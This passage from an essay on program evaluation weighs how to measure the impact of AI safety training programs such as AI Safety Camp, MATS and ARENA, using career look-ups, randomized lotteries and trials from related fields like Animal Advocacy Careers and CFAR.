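To avoid depending on who replied, the team also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterward, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. After examining these 21 more closely, they removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

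Holton and Yagudin estimated 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. At that rate, a camp with 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000 would spend $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Their middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000.

Looking people up solved the problem of missing replies but didn't provide a comparison group. Camp participants were already interested in AI safety, as the assessment acknowledges, and some of the 8 might have started publishing anyway. If 4 percent of similar people who never attended had changed direction over the same years, the camp would account for about 4 of the 8, and the cost per researcher would double. The filter could also be too strict, since someone with experience in a related field might still have needed the camp to move into AI safety.

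For their estimate, Holton and Yagudin also assumed that more AI safety research is good, that the camp does no harm and that established researchers gain nothing from it. They didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

They also declared a conflict of interest. Both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. The organizers paid Arb $10,000, and both the organizers and the directors commented on a draft. Holton investigated independently, but the assessment's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp is Arb's other director. The assessment explains each step, so readers can judge the method, but someone without ties to the camp should repeat the step from 21 people to 8, which relied on judgment.

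In a comment on the assessment, one alum described going from the camp to an introductory course and then to two rounds of MATS. Each program could count this person as a new researcher, so a funder who added up their reports could count one career several times. A commenter from MATS wrote that much of its impact comes from speeding up people who would have entered the field eventually. If a program brings someone's first research job forward by a year, a comparison would show a large effect after six months but might show none after three years. Evaluators therefore need to follow up more than once to tell whether a program led someone into the field or only helped them enter it sooner.

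The same search would be far more informative if it covered applicants who had been rejected by lottery. Because the search doesn't need applicants' cooperation, it would also avoid the low response rates of the university's surveys.

### Trials in related fields

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, has run two randomized trials of career support. One tested an online course of about nine weeks with 321 applicants, and the other tested a one-hour advice call with 134. In each trial, about half of the applicants got the service and the rest were turned down with an apology. Six months later, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, career plans, actions and expected impact.

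In the first analysis, people invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans than the control group. Among those offered a call, the share who had done each of several things, such as finding a new role that could help animals, was about 10 percentage points higher than in the control group. Attitudes hardly changed. But many people in both trials didn't answer the second survey, especially in the control groups, so comparing those who did answer was no longer a randomized comparison. Another organization reanalyzed the data with different methods and found effects of about the same size, but none was statistically significant.

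Low participation also weakened the course trial, in which 42 of the 161 people invited completed the whole course. Even if everyone had answered, the trial could reliably have detected only an average effect of at least about 0.31 standard deviations across all those invited.

Animal Advocacy Careers checked its findings by looking up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. It considered the results promising, though the check probably came too soon for many people to have changed jobs. A commenter suggested having someone rate the jobs without knowing who had received the service, and paying people enough that nearly everyone would answer the survey. Neither trial tested what people had learned.

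The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills in four-day workshops, gave up on using a control group after running a trial in 2012 with 15 randomly admitted applicants and 17 controls. By the formula above, that trial could reliably detect only effects of about 1 standard deviation or larger.

*2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Keys, explains that random admission would have been expensive for the center's next study, because the center would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them out for a year. Instead, the center surveyed 196 people before their workshop and 135 of them again about a year later. The largest improvement, in how people said they approached projects, had an effect size of 0.45. Half of the group answered a logic puzzle before the workshop, and the other half answered it afterward. In the first half, 34 percent got it right, compared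 with 43 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

Keys looked for other evidence on what would have happened without the workshop. Conscientiousness rose by 0.24 standard deviations, while people in their twenties normally gain about 0.03 a year. The time between surveys varied from 190 to 564 days, and participants with longer gaps hadn't improved more, as they would have if they had been improving steadily without the workshop.

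This is a good use of the data, but it doesn't rule out a quick recovery. People may sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck, and feel better within a few months whatever they do. They would then look the same after 190 days as after 564. Keys thought this was unlikely to have inflated the results much, partly because the center's staff believed people tended to arrive at a slightly high point in their lives. Comparing participants with people on a waiting list would have tested that belief.

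### Is a trial worth the trouble?

For a program with more good applicants than places, the main extra cost is testing people who don't attend. Paying 30 of them $200 each to take both tests would cost $6,000 per cohort, or $24,000 for four cohorts, plus marking. That is more than the $10,000 AI Safety Camp paid for its assessment, but it would produce an estimate of what participants learned. It would make little sense for a program as small as TARA, whose first cohort cost A$18,880 in total, unless several programs shared the expense.

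A lottery among borderline candidates affects who gets the last places but doesn't increase the number of people rejected, which at ARENA was about 94 percent of applicants. Applicants may still find it unfair, especially if they have worked hard on their applications. But it is arguably more honest than claiming to know which of two similar applicants is better, given how poorly coding scores predicted mentors' ratings at MATS. The program should tell applicants about the lottery in advance and ask for their consent to the follow-up tests.

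The objection is much stronger when a program has room for everyone. Animal Advocacy Careers turned people away to create its control groups, and the trials were part of the reason it had helped relatively few people by the time it reported. An AI Safety Camp alum recalled that the camp accepted about 80 percent of applicants in 2018. Such a program has few rejected applicants to follow and would have to leave places empty to hold a lottery. It could use a waiting list instead, if it runs often enough that nobody has to wait long.

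Programs with small cohorts can pool results from several rounds. Cohodes and colleagues combined three years of applicants even though the first year's draw had slightly different rules, and leaving that year out made little difference. A program should compare participants with applicants from the same round before combining the rounds, because someone who studied alone in 2024 is a poor comparison for a participant in 2026, who would have had much better AI tools.

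Programs with similar courses could also pool their results. TARA had 46 applicants for 21 places. If TARA and ARENA gave their applicants the same test on the topics both courses cover, their results could be combined, though the estimate would be an average for a full-time course and a part-time one.

Courses also change between cohorts. ARENA 8.0 added a chapter on alignment science and new material on interpretability, reinforcement learning and AI control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it can't be trusted). A trial over four cohorts would therefore estimate the average effect of four somewhat different courses. That estimate is still useful to a funder, because the organization it supports will keep changing its course. To keep the results comparable, the test should focus on skills every version teaches, such as debugging code that trains a model.

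An organizer who wants to know whether the new chapter works needs a different experiment. ARENA could randomly split a cohort for a few days, teach the new chapter to one half and another topic to the other, test everyone on both, and then swap the halves so that nobody misses any of the course. This could show within a week whether the new chapter teaches what it is supposed to, though not what ARENA adds to self-study.
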